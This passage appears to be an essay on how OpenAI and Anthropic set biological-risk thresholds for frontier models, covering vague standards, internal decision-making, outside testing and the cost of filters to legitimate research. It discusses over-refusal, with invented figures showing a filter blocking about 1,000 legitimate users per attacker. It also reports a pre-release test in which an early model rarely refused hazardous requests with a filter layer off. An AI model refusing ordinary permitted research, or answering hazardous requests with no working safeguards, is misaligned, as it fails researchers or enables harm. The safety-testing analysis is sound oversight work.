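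OpenAI was still using the two levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the models probably don't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but isn't confident. Anthropic already treats its leading models as past its threshold for known weapons.

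When setting safeguards, both companies now assume that AI can make known biological or chemical attack routes easier for people with basic training. But the ratings give little indication of how much easier. ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 were both rated High in biology, despite 16 months of rapid progress between them.

Tests for novel threats need answers that aren't yet public. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's exploratory tests, in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which is too few results to distinguish between similar models.

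### Vague thresholds and companies that judge themselves

Critics object that words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" let a company decide as it likes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post, says the current version is clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic admits that it can't say in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It argues that fixed tests may miss emerging risks or lead to excessive caution, and that the best tests change too often to write into a policy. The virology test supports this argument. When experts answered the 2025 survey, it looked like a precise warning sign that was still far off, but a model had passed it within months.

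However, the reply only explains why a company can't tie a threshold to a particular test. The company could still state in advance how much uplift would count as significant, or how likely a dangerous ability must be before the company acts. Outsiders could then check its decision against that standard even if the tests had changed.

The same people also build the models, interpret the evidence and decide what to do. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research. A biological risk alone doesn't trigger this requirement, but a trust that helps govern the company can request a review.

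At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees them. In August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work between other departments.

Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be true, but any company that wanted to continue could make the same argument.

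The companies' best answer is outside testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions before OpenAI released the model. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability instead of a distinct jump. It also found that one early version rarely refused a set of hazardous requests when a layer of filters was switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. This shows that outsiders can catch a problem the company has missed, but OpenAI still made the final decision. SecureBio first got access 22 days before the public release.

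The critical post on OpenAI's framework also argues that misuse is less worrying because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does, and a company can withdraw a model it offers through its own service. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, which are frequent, than for biology, where the first successful attack could be very large. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, which a company can't withdraw once they are released.

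### The cost to useful science

The opposite complaint is that precaution hinders research. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask similar questions, and there are far more researchers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100,000 people who ask about viruses is an attacker, and that a filter stops 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. The filter would stop about 1,000 legitimate users for every attacker it stopped.

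Companies usually respond by making exceptions for people they can vet. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, that helps trusted developers prepare for pandemics. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for its specialised biology model.

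Such exceptions work best for scientists at well-known institutions. A student or a researcher at a small foreign institute may find it harder to qualify. Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish what they intend, as Anthropic found in its five biology cases.

Defenders of precaution can also point to the number of deaths the safeguards might prevent. On the 2025 survey's medians, if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. That is at least 850 expected deaths avoided a year. Some of this benefit comes from screening orders of genetic material, though, which doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI. To decide whether the rest justifies restricting AI use, we would need a comparable estimate of how many lives the blocked or delayed research would have saved.
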